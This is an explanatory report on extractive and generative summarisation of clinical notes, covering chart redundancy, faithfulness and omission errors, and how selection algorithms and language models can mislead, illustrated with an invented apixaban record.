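# Extractive and generative (abstractive) summaries of clinical notes: conciseness, faithfulness and clinician trust

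## Clinical notes and two ways of summarising them

Clinical text summarisation uses software to shorten a patient's record so that a clinician can read it in the time available. The software can copy passages from the notes, which gives an *extractive* summary, or write new sentences that paraphrase, merge and condense the notes, which gives an *abstractive* summary. Abstractive summaries are now also called *generative*, because the software that writes them is usually a large language model, trained on large amounts of text to produce prose word by word. *Hybrid* systems select passages or facts and then rewrite them, or link each rewritten statement to quoted source text.

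Clinicians use summaries of clinical notes to catch up on patients they have never met and to draft discharge letters. They may not read a summary that is too long, and a mistake about a drug can cause harm. Much of the research therefore examines how far brevity and accuracy conflict.

### What a record contains

An electronic patient record holds structured data, such as measurements, orders and coded diagnoses, as well as notes, the free text in which staff write down what they found and did. These include admission notes, daily progress notes, consultants' opinions, nursing notes, records of telephone calls and, at the end of a hospital stay, a discharge summary. In American record software, each author normally creates a new document for each encounter (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*). Information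 about one illness is therefore scattered across many notes, organised by date and author.

Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted every note on file when a patient arrived at either of two emergency departments in Wisconsin. In 2006, the year the electronic record came in, the median chart had 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 it had 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. These counts leave out laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other hospitals. An emergency physician who takes on three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes for each, and spends at most a few of them on the "chart biopsy", a quick skim of old notes before meeting the patient.

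Steinkamp and colleagues found a far shorter median of 4,285 words per patient at Penn Medicine, a Pennsylvania health system. The gap is probably due to how patients were counted. They counted each patient once over six years, regardless of the number of visits. Patterson and colleagues counted a patient's chart at every emergency department visit, so frequent visitors, who have longer charts, had more weight.

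About half of the text in clinical notes is repetition. Steinkamp and colleagues searched 104 million Penn Medicine notes from 2015 to 2020 and marked as duplicate any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the collection starts in 2015 and that year's notes had few earlier ones to match. The method also misses repetition that a clinician reworded, so the true share is probably higher.

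Another way to measure repetition is to compare each note only with the same author's previous note on the same patient, which avoids the problem of the starting date. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* and found that the median share of identical text in outpatient notes at an Oregon academic centre rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, while median length grew from 401 words to 642. Copying and pasting explains only part of this, since in 2018 templates supplied 55.9% of the text, while clinicians typed 29.4% and pasted 14.7%.

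Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, used software logs that record where each character of a note came from. They found that the share of pasted text in residents' progress notes in one intensive care unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. One reviewer then checked the pasted text in 173 notes against drug charts, laboratory results and signed orders. In 86% of the notes it contained at least one error, and the average was about three per note. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Another 11% were "temporal" errors, meaning statements that were true when first written but no longer were. The study covered one unit and relied on one reviewer, but the finding matters for any summariser because the errors are already in the notes it summarises.

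Researchers outside a hospital can seldom get access to records like these, so many use MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database of deidentified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its contents. According to PhysioNet, the site that distributes it, the notes module of the fourth version holds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. The module does not include daily progress notes.

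### An invented record

The three notes below are invented. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. Doctors prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Its main danger is bleeding.

| Day | Note |
|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted with palpitations. ECG: new atrial fibrillation. Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started today. Plan: rate control, on apixaban. |
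| 3 | Black stools overnight. Haemoglobin down from 12.1 to 8.4 g/dL. Gastrointestinal bleed. Apixaban stopped. |
| 5 | No further bleeding. Haemoglobin 8.8 g/dL, stable. Plan: rate control, on apixaban. Home tomorrow. |

On day 5 the physician carried the plan forward from day 1 without correcting it. The latest note still lists apixaban as a current medication, although the patient has not taken it for two days. Grattan and colleagues illustrate one type of error with a similar case, in which the drug chart shows that staff stopped heparin, another anticoagulant, but the note lists it as continuing.

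### Who reads the summary

How much harm the stale line does depends on the reader. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) separate two uses of a summary. One is a first look at an unfamiliar patient, where the summary condenses years of notes by many people. The other is writing up care that the clinician has just given. The standard example of the second is the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay and why. It is hard to write even for someone who was there, because there are so many notes. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) trained their summariser on Columbia University data in which a stay averaged 41 notes.

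A physician who stopped the apixaban on day 3 will notice "on apixaban" in a draft, because it contradicts what she remembers doing. An emergency physician who meets the same patient a month later has no such memory to check it against. Parambath and colleagues argue more generally that clinicians without a mental picture of the patient may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a model's mistake. They did not test this; their study measured whether 46 clinicians found an interface easy to use, and did not count the errors that readers missed. The argument is plausible, and it means that an error rate that is tolerable in a draft discharge letter may not be tolerable in a chart review. Some readers fall in between, such as a doctor who took over the ward on day 4 and is writing up a stay she knows mostly from the notes.

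### A scale of copying

Copying and rewriting are two ends of a spectrum. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) define five points on it in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, based on how the information in a sentence relates to its source passage. They studied general question answering from web sources, but the scale also applies to clinical notes. The examples below use the day 3 note.

| Point | What the writer may do | Example |
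|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Present source passages and nothing else | Gastrointestinal bleed. Apixaban stopped. |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few linking words | On day 3 there was a "Gastrointestinal bleed", with "Apixaban stopped". |
| Paraphrased | Change the words and keep all the information | The patient bled from the gut, and the team discontinued apixaban. |
| Entailed | Drop or condense information, adding none | By day 3 the patient was off apixaban. |
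| Abstractive | Add claims that the passage does not support | Apixaban caused the bleed, so the team stopped it. |

The last example shows how small the final step can be. Anticoagulants can cause bleeding, and most doctors would guess that one did here, but nobody wrote that in the note.

Worledge and colleagues reserve "abstractive" for the far end of the scale. Most of the clinical literature uses the word for any summary in new words, including paraphrased and entailed ones, and this report does the same. It counts quoted text as hybrid, along with systems that extract first and then rewrite. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, reviews 30 clinical studies from 2019 to mid-2024. Of these, 17 used abstractive methods, 7 extractive and 2 hybrid. Some studies tried more than one method, and ten did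 not state theirs. Half of the 30 relied on MIMIC.

Here is an extractive summary of the whole invented record:

> ECG: new atrial fibrillation. Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started today. Gastrointestinal bleed. Apixaban stopped. No further bleeding.

And a generative one:

> Apixaban, begun for new atrial fibrillation, stopped on day 3 after a gastrointestinal bleed; no bleeding since.

Both summaries are sound, and they are almost the same length because the notes are already terse. The generative summary is more informative, since it includes the reason for the drug and the day it stopped. The extractive summary copies the word "today" without the date, so a reader cannot tell which day it means.

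Either method can go wrong on the same record. An extractive system that favours the most recent note might return this:

> ECG: new atrial fibrillation. Haemoglobin 8.8 g/dL, stable. Plan: rate control, on apixaban. Home tomorrow.

The summary uses only words from the notes but omits the bleed, so the patient appears to be going home on the drug that her doctors stopped because of it. A similar error has occurred with real notes. Adams and colleagues asked clinicians to check hospital courses written by a fine-tuned model from the generation before today's large language models. One statement the clinicians marked as wrong, "Rest - as per assessment", was copied verbatim from an earlier note, but the patient was gravely ill by discharge. The system was abstractive, so a summary with new wording elsewhere can still contain an outdated copied line.

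A generative system meets the same contradiction between day 3 and day 5 and may smooth it over:

> Apixaban, begun for new atrial fibrillation, stopped on day 3 after a gastrointestinal bleed and restarted by day 5.

No note records a restart. The sentence is fluent and reconciles the two entries. A reader who checks it against the day 5 note will find "on apixaban" there and may take that as confirmation.

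### Naming the errors

The last two summaries differ in kind, and the literature has terms for the difference, though authors do not all use them the same way. A summary is *faithful* if the source record supports every statement in it. The *source record* means the notes that the summariser received, which may be a small part of the chart. A summary is *factually accurate* if its statements are true of the patient. If a summariser receives only the day 5 note, "on apixaban" is faithful but false. If the team warned the patient to come back in case of bleeding but nobody wrote it down, a summary that mentions the warning is accurate but unfaithful.

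Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished unsupported content from false content in one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as hallucination, but held that true additions from background knowledge could be acceptable if they made the summary better. That view is reasonable for sports reports but harder to defend for medical records, where a reader who looks for the source of an added fact will not find one and so cannot tell whether it is correct. In their study, over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong, though those models were far weaker than current ones.

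Clinical studies usually divide unsupported statements into inaccuracies and hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had emergency residents check summaries by GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) against the original notes. An error is an *inaccuracy* if the note contains the correct value but the summary gets it wrong. For example, one summary reported a bedside eye-movement examination as positive when the note recorded it as negative. An error is a *hallucination*, which some authors call a confabulation or fabrication, if the note contains no correct value, as when another summary included follow-up appointments in rheumatology and neurology that appear nowhere in the note. In the invented record, "apixaban 2.5 mg" would be an inaccuracy and the restart is a hallucination.

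An *omission* is clinically relevant information in the source record that the summary lacks, like the bleed in the bad extractive summary. This is the least objective of the categories because someone has to judge what was relevant. Williams and colleagues left that judgement to their reviewers, who listed a laceration and a heart murmur among the omissions. The "Missing" category in Adams and colleagues' work is narrower, covering only missing details about something the summary does mention, so a diagnosis that the summary leaves out entirely does not count.

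*Conciseness* means giving the reader what is needed in few words, without repetition or irrelevant detail. It is normally measured by ratings. In a Dutch evaluation, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians scored conciseness from 1 to 5, along with completeness (all clinically relevant events and decisions) and correctness (accuracy and factual consistency). This definition of correctness combines faithfulness and factual accuracy. The study measured trust with one yes-or-no question, whether the clinician would trust the summary for routine clinical use.

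### The expected trade-off

People commonly expect copied summaries to be safer but longer than rewritten ones. A study outside medicine by Worledge and colleagues gives this some support. They had people judge answers to web questions, most of them written by GPT-4, that ranged from extractive to abstractive. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% towards the abstractive end, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and readers took up to three times as long to check a citation.

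Extractive summaries are less safe than they are expected to be. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, trace the expectation to studies which found that summaries became more faithful as they copied more, and which may have left the impression that copied text must be faithful. They had people examine 1,600 summaries of news articles from 16 extractive systems, and 30.3% had at least one problem that could mislead. The most common problem, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word like "he" or "that" separated from what it referred to. False readings were much rarer, with 3.9% of summaries attaching such a word to the wrong thing and 1.1% joining sentences in a way that implied a connection the article did not make. Copying therefore protected fairly well against false statements but much less well against misleading ones. Clinical notes have fewer pronouns than news stories,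 but they contain many words like "today" and many plans that have expired. The invented record shows how either can mislead even when copied exactly.

For clinical notes, the trade-off between conciseness and faithfulness is still a hypothesis. A fair test would give both kinds of summariser the same notes, ask for the same content, and count errors as well as words. Most recent clinical studies, including that of Mehri and colleagues, instead compare generative summaries with physicians' own, so they cannot show whether extractive summaries would have been better.

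## How extractive systems choose and copy text

An extractive summariser copies passages from the source, so the quality of its summary depends on which passages it picks and how it orders them. Goldstein and Carbonell (1998), in *Summarization*, described steps that most later systems follow. The program cuts the text into passages and scores each one for relevance. It then picks the best passages up to a length limit, avoiding repetition, and puts them in a readable order. Their examples were news stories and a dissertation, and each step is harder with clinical notes.

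### Cutting the notes into units

The sentence is the obvious unit to copy, but a sentence in a clinical note often contains several facts, and some notes have hardly any punctuation. *Exploring optimal granularity for extractive summarization of unstructured health records* (Ando, Okumura et al., 2022) compared three units on the records of 24,641 internal medicine patients at five Japanese hospitals: whole sentences, grammatical clauses, and "clinical segments", the paper's term for the smallest stretch of text that still carries a medical fact. One sentence in the records states that the patient's advanced dementia makes discharge home difficult and that her family will have to arrange a place in a care facility. It splits into four clinical segments, or into seven clauses, one of which is a single grammatical word.

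Ando and colleagues trained the same kind of model to extract clinical segments, sentences or clauses, and compared each model's output with the physician's own discharge summary. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share, on a scale of 0 to 100. Clinical segments scored 36.15, sentences 31.91 and clauses 25.18. An extracted sentence probably includes irrelevant facts along with the useful one, while a clause can be too short to mean anything. The ranking may not hold in English, because Japanese clauses are unusually short. All three units scored low on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. The best score was 3.12, so even the best extracts reproduced very few of the physicians' phrases.

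Small units also lose their context. When Goldstein and Carbonell summarised the dissertation, one extracted sentence referred to the quantities "s", "c" and "t", which the author had defined elsewhere. Extracting whole paragraphs would have kept more of the definitions but made the summary longer.

### Scoring the units

The oldest scoring methods compare words. A common scheme, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one passage and rare elsewhere, so "apixaban" counts for more than "patient". The program then measures how similar each passage is to a query, such as the name of a disease. If the user has no query, Goldstein and Carbonell use an average of the whole document instead.

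Another method, LexRank, favours sentences that resemble many others, on the theory that writers repeat what matters. This works well on news. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 109,726 hospital stays at Columbia University's medical centre, using the physician's hospital-course paragraph as the reference summary. LexRank scored 18 on ROUGE-1, compared with 17 for sentences picked at random. The researchers attributed this mainly to copying and pasting, which repeats names, dates and imported data that no summary needs. LexRank also favoured very long sentences, many of which were actually imported lists.

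The invented apixaban record shows the effect on a small scale. *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents* measures similarity as twice the number of words two sentences share, divided by the total number of words in both. Summing each sentence's similarity to the other eleven in the record puts "Plan: rate control, on apixaban" first, with 1.45, and "Apixaban stopped" second, with 0.79. The outdated plan ranks first only because the physician pasted it, so the record contains an identical copy. Without that copy, "Apixaban stopped" ranks first, with 0.51 to the plan's 0.45.

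Trained classifiers learn from examples instead of following such rules. Having doctors mark the important sentences in thousands of records would be too expensive, so researchers derive the labels from discharge summaries that physicians have already written. Ando and colleagues ranked every unit in the notes by the word pairs it shared with the discharge summary, then labelled units as correct from the top of the list down until they reached 1,200 characters. The Columbia researchers repeatedly added the sentence that raised the ROUGE score most, and stopped when no sentence raised it further. Their trained classifier scored 27 on ROUGE-1, well above LexRank. The labelling procedure, which uses the physician's summary, scored 50, and that is roughly the most a classifier trained this way could score.

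These labels are a rough guide to what matters clinically. The Columbia researchers also built summaries by replacing each sentence of the real summary with the closest match from other patients' hospital courses. These scored 58 on ROUGE-1, against 52 for the closest matches from the patient's own notes. Text that sounds like a discharge summary can therefore score well on word overlap even when it describes someone else.

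### Searching for a particular diagnosis

A reader with a specific question needs different sentences from one who wants an overview. *Query-Focused EHR Summarization to Aid Imaging Diagnosis* (McInerney, Dabiri and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for radiologists, who typically have less than ten minutes for a case and almost no time for old notes. The radiologist names a possible diagnosis, and the system returns sentences relevant to it. Because the researchers had no labelled sentences to train on, they trained the model to predict, from notes written before a scan, which diagnosis codes would appear in the record afterwards. The weight the model gave each sentence in making that prediction served as the sentence's relevance score.

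Radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston marked the relevant sentences in a small test set. The best version of the model ranked a relevant sentence above an irrelevant one 84% of the time, compared with 58% for TF-IDF and 50% for chance. Word matching was at a disadvantage because only 361 of the 1,840 relevant sentences shared any scored word with the description of the diagnosis.

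The practical gain was smaller. The model's top 20 sentences for each query contained 27.5% of the sentences radiologists had marked, compared with 16.3% for TF-IDF. When radiologists judged the top 20 on new patients, they found 18.6% of the model's sentences relevant and 17.3% of those from TF-IDF. Both were still far better than reading the record from the start, where about 2% of sentences were relevant. But a radiologist using the model would have to read about five sentences to find a useful one, and would miss most of the useful sentences in the record.

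### Avoiding repetition

If a program simply takes the highest-scoring sentences, it may take the same one several times. In the Columbia notes 23% of sentences were exact copies of earlier ones, and many others were lightly edited copies. Goldstein and Carbonell's remedy, *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), picks one sentence at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling what the summary already contains. At each step the program picks the sentence *s* with the highest value of

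> λ × Sim(*s*, *Q*) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(*s*, *t*)

Here *Q* is the query, Sim is a similarity score, and the maximum runs over every sentence *t* already in the summary. The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the program ignores repetition, and at 0 it considers only how much a sentence differs from those already in the summary.

The table applies the formula to the apixaban record, using the query "apixaban", λ = 0.7, a three-sentence limit and the word-overlap measure described above. It lists the four sentences that mention the drug and, for comparison, the bleed sentence.

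| Sentence | Similarity to query | Score, first pick | Score, second pick | Score, third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban stopped. (day 3) | 0.67 | **0.47** | – | – |
| Plan: rate control, on apixaban. (day 5) | 0.33 | 0.23 | **0.15** | – |
| Plan: rate control, on apixaban. (day 1) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started today. (day 1) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 | **0.11** |
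| Gastrointestinal bleed. (day 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program selects "Apixaban stopped" in the first round because half of its words match the query. In the second round, the day 5 plan scores 0.7 × 0.33 − 0.3 × 0.29, or 0.15, where 0.29 is its similarity to "Apixaban stopped". The day 1 plan has the same score, but this program breaks ties in favour of the later note. In the third round, the day 1 plan is identical to a sentence already in the summary, so its penalty is 0.3 and its score falls below zero. The program selects the start of treatment instead, which completes the summary. Without the penalty, the summary would have included both copies of the plan and left out the start date.

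The penalty has done its job, but the summary is dangerous. In date order it reads:

> Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started today. Apixaban stopped. Plan: rate control, on apixaban.

A reader will conclude that the doctors restarted the drug. If the program had broken the tie the other way, the same three sentences would have appeared in the correct order of start, plan, stop. MMR can detect that two sentences share words, but not that they contradict each other. The sentence about the bleed could not be selected because it shares no word with the query, and it scores the same as "Home tomorrow".

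Changing λ does not solve this. Goldstein and Carbonell suggested starting a search at about 0.3 to survey a subject and then moving to about 0.7 to focus. At 0.3, every remaining sentence about apixaban scores below zero after the first pick, so the program has to choose among the eight sentences that do not mention the drug, which all tie.

Extractive systems still need some control on repetition. In the Columbia study, a selector that had access to the reference summary but ignored repetition scored 32 on ROUGE-1, compared with 50 for the one that accounted for what it had already chosen.

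### Ordering and display

Goldstein and Carbonell suggested arranging the chosen passages in their original order, with the most important first, or in groups by topic. Physicians seldom describe a hospital stay in date order. They usually organise it by problem, covering heart failure with its drugs and tests, for example, and then kidney injury with its own. Adams and colleagues used a model that scores how coherent a text is to compare summaries with shuffled versions of the same sentences. The physicians' own paragraphs scored higher than their shuffled versions 86% of the time. Well-chosen sentences in date order did so only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

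Some extractive systems sort sentences under headings. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation*, trained a classifier that assigns each sentence in the notes to a section of the discharge summary or discards it. Each sentence in the output keeps a link to its source. Two reviewers, a clinical informatics fellow and a final-year medical student, rated the sectioning poorly, with an average of 1 out of 5 on 133 summaries made from a public database of intensive care records. In one sample, a blood test, an electrocardiogram and the patient's history of high blood pressure appear under the heading "Physical examination".

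### How much there is to copy

In a preliminary experiment, Ando and colleagues found that physicians had copied and pasted 20–31% of the sentences in Japanese discharge summaries from the inpatient notes. They suggest the share may be high because Japanese hospitals do not use dictation for discharge summaries, which makes pasting more convenient.

In the Columbia study, from the United States, physicians tended to start a hospital-course paragraph by pasting in a stock line with the patient's age, history and reason for admission, and then write the rest themselves. About 83% of the words in these paragraphs also occurred somewhere in the notes, but when Adams and colleagues split the shared text into unbroken runs, 64% of the runs were single words and 25% were pairs. The remaining 11% were very long and clustered at the start of the paragraph.

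A classifier trained on such paragraphs chose the first sentence well but did worse on later ones. At the median, its first pick was the seventh-best sentence available and its fifth pick was the forty-second best. The important facts are also spread widely through the notes. The average paragraph mentioned 26 distinct medical concepts, compared with 265 in the notes, and someone reading the notes in date order would have to read about 80% of them to find all of the paragraph's concepts that appeared there.

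Some of what physicians write in discharge summaries is not in the inpatient notes. Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, split 24 discharge summaries from the same five hospitals into 772 segments and searched the inpatient notes for the source of each. Software counted a segment as found if at least half of its word pairs appeared in the notes, and a researcher and two medical professionals checked the other 408 by hand. They found no source in the notes for 38.7% of all segments. The share ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital, and 24 summaries is a small sample.

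Most of the material missing from the inpatient notes was recorded elsewhere. The checkers attributed 43% of it to the patient's earlier records and 18% to referral letters. Another 11% came from no document and was presumably what the physician remembered or concluded. Diagnoses were especially hard to trace, with 53% missing from the inpatient notes. An extractive system can therefore recover much more if it receives the older records and letters along with the current notes, but it cannot copy conclusions that nobody wrote down.

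### How true quotations mislead

The best evidence that accurate quotations can mislead comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues that used 100 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Two of four trained annotators read each summary separately, then compared notes. Most of the examples in the table come from an article about a plan to clear rubbish from Mount Everest.

| Error | Share of summaries | Example |
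|---|---|---|
| A referring word points to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "That's why" a team will collect rubbish follows a sentence about climbers failing to reach the summit |
| A referring word points to nothing | 15.4% | The summary opens with "That's why" and never gives the reason |
| Two fragments join into a false statement | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs on into "to clean up the trash" |
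| A linking word has lost its other half | 10.7% | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" |
| The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% | A summary of another article suggests that the wrong contestants won an eating competition |

The system that copied the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems, and the two that chose sentences to maximise ROUGE against a human summary caused the most. The clinical classifiers described above learn from labels made in much the same way, so training them to imitate those labels more closely could make their extracts more misleading.

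These errors are hard to catch automatically. Of five existing measures, only one correlated more than weakly with the annotators' overall judgements. Zhang and colleagues built their own detector, which flagged 32 summaries as containing a word that referred to the wrong thing. It was right about 28 of them but missed more than half of the summaries with this error. A simple program that replaced the faulty word with the correct name repaired 16 of the 28.

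The researchers did not test clinical notes. The closest material they checked was 23 extracts from biomedical research papers, in which they found nine errors. In clinical notes, extraction can also separate a line from its heading. If a note lists "Breast cancer at 45" under "Family history", a program that copies the line without the heading makes a relative's cancer look like the patient's own.

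Unlike a news article written in one sitting, a patient's notes also build up over time, and older ones go out of date. The apixaban summary above shows the result when a program places an old plan after a newer decision. Copying forward makes this worse because it gives an old statement a recent date. A program that favours recent notes will collect errors like those Grattan and colleagues found in pasted text. A link to the source will not expose these errors, because the source contains the same words.

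One of the sample summaries by Landes and colleagues has several of these faults. The patient, a 47-year-old man with a stroke, walked out of the hospital before the team could see him. The physician's summary records that he left against medical advice before anyone examined him, and that he was prescribed no medications. The extract copies his history in detail and reports that he is "to be admitted" to the stroke service. The only sign that he had left is the phrase "Pt eloped prior to being seen", inside a pasted block of signatures and timestamps at the top. The extract mentions the cardiology consultation but leaves out the cardiologists' advice to repeat the heart tests and order an ultrasound scan.

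An extractive summary can be correct but incomplete. The same two reviewers gave the 133 summaries from the public database a perfect 5 for correctness and about 3 for readability, but only 1 for completeness. They also gave a 1 when asked whether they preferred the generated summary. The correctness question covered only what the summary contained. The omissions came partly from the training data, because the matching procedure had marked about 64,000 of 74,000 sentences as ones to discard, and the classifier learned to discard nearly everything. The database also lacks notes from outside intensive care. A system with access to more of the record would probably omit less, but a correctness score for the copied sentences would not reflect the improvement.

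### What language models have changed

Large language models have made most of the older scoring methods obsolete. A model can recognise that "black stools" bears on a question about apixaban even though the two share no words, and it needs no training labels from old discharge summaries. It can also process the question and the whole note together, whereas older programs compared sentences one by one. Usually, the program numbers the sentences in the note and asks the model for the numbers of the relevant ones. It can then print those sentences straight from the record, so the model cannot alter the wording.

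ArchEHR-QA is a public competition on answering patients' questions from their hospital notes. In *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025), a model labelled each sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant, then wrote an answer from the sentences it had chosen. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues reversed the order in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Their models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from late 2025, first drafted several answers that cited numbered sentences, then decided which sentences those answers needed. The team reasoned that it is easier to identify what supports a given answer than to judge relevance in the abstract.

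Their entry came third in the contest to find the right sentences. On 47 test cases, 59% of the sentences it chose were ones that expert annotators had marked as essential, or 74% if supplementary sentences also count as correct. It found only 67% of all the essential sentences, even though the task is narrower than summarising, because each case has a specific question and an excerpt from one patient's notes. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. The team got its best result by running seven versions of the system and keeping the sentences that at least four of them chose. This beat its best single entry by about three points, which suggests that a single run can easily leave out a sentence that another would include.

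Drafting the answer first can lead the model to discard evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose the question is whether the patient in the invented record takes apixaban, and every draft relies on the day 5 plan and answers yes. The model then treats the plan as essential and may discard "Apixaban stopped", the one sentence that would have corrected the drafts, because it supports none of them. Writing several independent drafts makes this less likely if at least one is correct. Arvan and colleagues did not report how often it happened.

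## How generative systems rewrite a record and where errors enter

Before a generative summariser writes anything, software has to choose notes from the chart and fit them into the model's input. A fact lost at either stage cannot reach the summary, however good the model. Hospitals already use such tools, including a chart summariser built into Epic Systems' record software, ChatEHR at Stanford and Chart Hero at Penn Medicine (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026, *OmitEHR*).

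### Choosing the notes

The simplest way to select notes for a summary is by type. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried Epic's chart summariser on the records of recent patients. The tool used only discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians, so it could not mention a patient's black stools if only a nurse had recorded them.

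Another rule selects notes by length. NYU Langone Health in New York tested a different Epic tool, which drafts hospital courses, on 100 admissions from December 2023. The tool processed only notes longer than 500 characters (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). That presumably removes a lot of clutter, but it would also remove a one-line note saying that a doctor had stopped a drug.

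A model can itself choose which notes to summarize. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write one-sentence introductions to emergency patients in San Francisco. The model received up to seven notes from each patient's last hospital stay, one of each type, and selected those relevant to the current complaint, 3.7 on average. It chose the electrocardiogram report for all eight patients who were short of breath and for none of the 23 with abdominal pain. Most doctors would find these choices sensible, but heart attacks sometimes cause abdominal pain, and the summary for such a patient would be written without the electrocardiogram report.

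### Fitting the notes into the prompt

The *prompt* is all the text that the model receives. It usually contains instructions, the notes and sometimes a few examples of good summaries. Williams and colleagues used a short prompt for their emergency summaries. They told the model that it was an emergency physician, asked for a discharge summary and forbade any information that was not in the note. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, a 2026 comparison of nine models, each note came with its date and type. Dates matter in the apixaban record because without them "Apixaban stopped" and "on apixaban" contradict each other, and the model has no way to determine which came later.

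A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its *context window*, is measured in *tokens*, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. The models in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) had windows ranging from 4,096 tokens for Llama-2, an open model from 2023, to a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024. Epic's chart summariser in San Diego ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which had 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together. That is about 6,000 words, a tenth of the length of the median chart in Patterson and colleagues' Wisconsin study. Physicians mentioned the limit in 27 comments, and one complained that it had left room for only two notes.

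When a chart is too long for the model's context window, software can discard the oldest notes. This is crude, but it keeps the remaining notes whole and in order. If the window had room for only one note from the apixaban record, the software would keep the day 5 note, the only one that is wrong about the drug.

Retrieval is more selective. One configuration in *A Living Benchmark* split the notes into overlapping 800-character pieces, ranked them by how well they matched a question, and gave the model the top 50. The study's retrieval set-ups ordered the pieces by rank, so a later event could come before an earlier one, and the model had to work out the order of events from the timestamps.

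The third approach is to summarise the record in parts and then summarise the summaries. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) tested a rolling version that works through a record in consecutive seven-day windows. The NYU tool had more stages:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in its November 2023 version, summarised each note separately.
2. GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, combined the note summaries into one summary for each day.
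3. GPT-4 compared each day with the day before and wrote a summary of what had changed.
4. The model wrote the hospital course from the summarised admission note, the first day's summary and the list of daily changes.

Small and colleagues report that these summaries of summaries frequently led to errors of chronology. The invented record illustrates how this could happen. On day 3 the change is "apixaban stopped". On day 5 the pasted plan, which is out of date, still reads "on apixaban". When the third stage compares this with the previous entry, it would probably report a change that never happened, "apixaban resumed". The final stage never receives the original notes, so it cannot find the mistake.

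Larger context windows have removed much of the need for this staged design. Kahl and colleagues report a 400,000-token window for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, and the median Wisconsin chart would take up roughly 80,000 tokens. Small and colleagues expect newer models to make staging unnecessary. Some of it may remain in use because model providers charge by the token. Kahl and colleagues add that longer inputs take more time and sometimes confuse the output.

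### Writing one token at a time

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The software takes one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end. When a setting called *temperature* is zero, the software takes the most probable token each time, and at higher values it sometimes takes a less probable one.

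Suppose the model has written "Apixaban, begun for new atrial fibrillation, was". The notes make "stopped" likely but also give some weight to "continued", because "apixaban" appears next to "on" in two plans and next to "stopped" only once. General medical knowledge also favors "continued", since most patients with atrial fibrillation who start apixaban stay on it. If the model picks "continued", the following tokens have to fit that word, and the sentence may end "at 5 mg twice daily", which attaches a real dose from the day 1 note to a false statement. No step in the procedure compares the finished sentence with the record. Setting the temperature to zero, as Williams and colleagues did, makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate.

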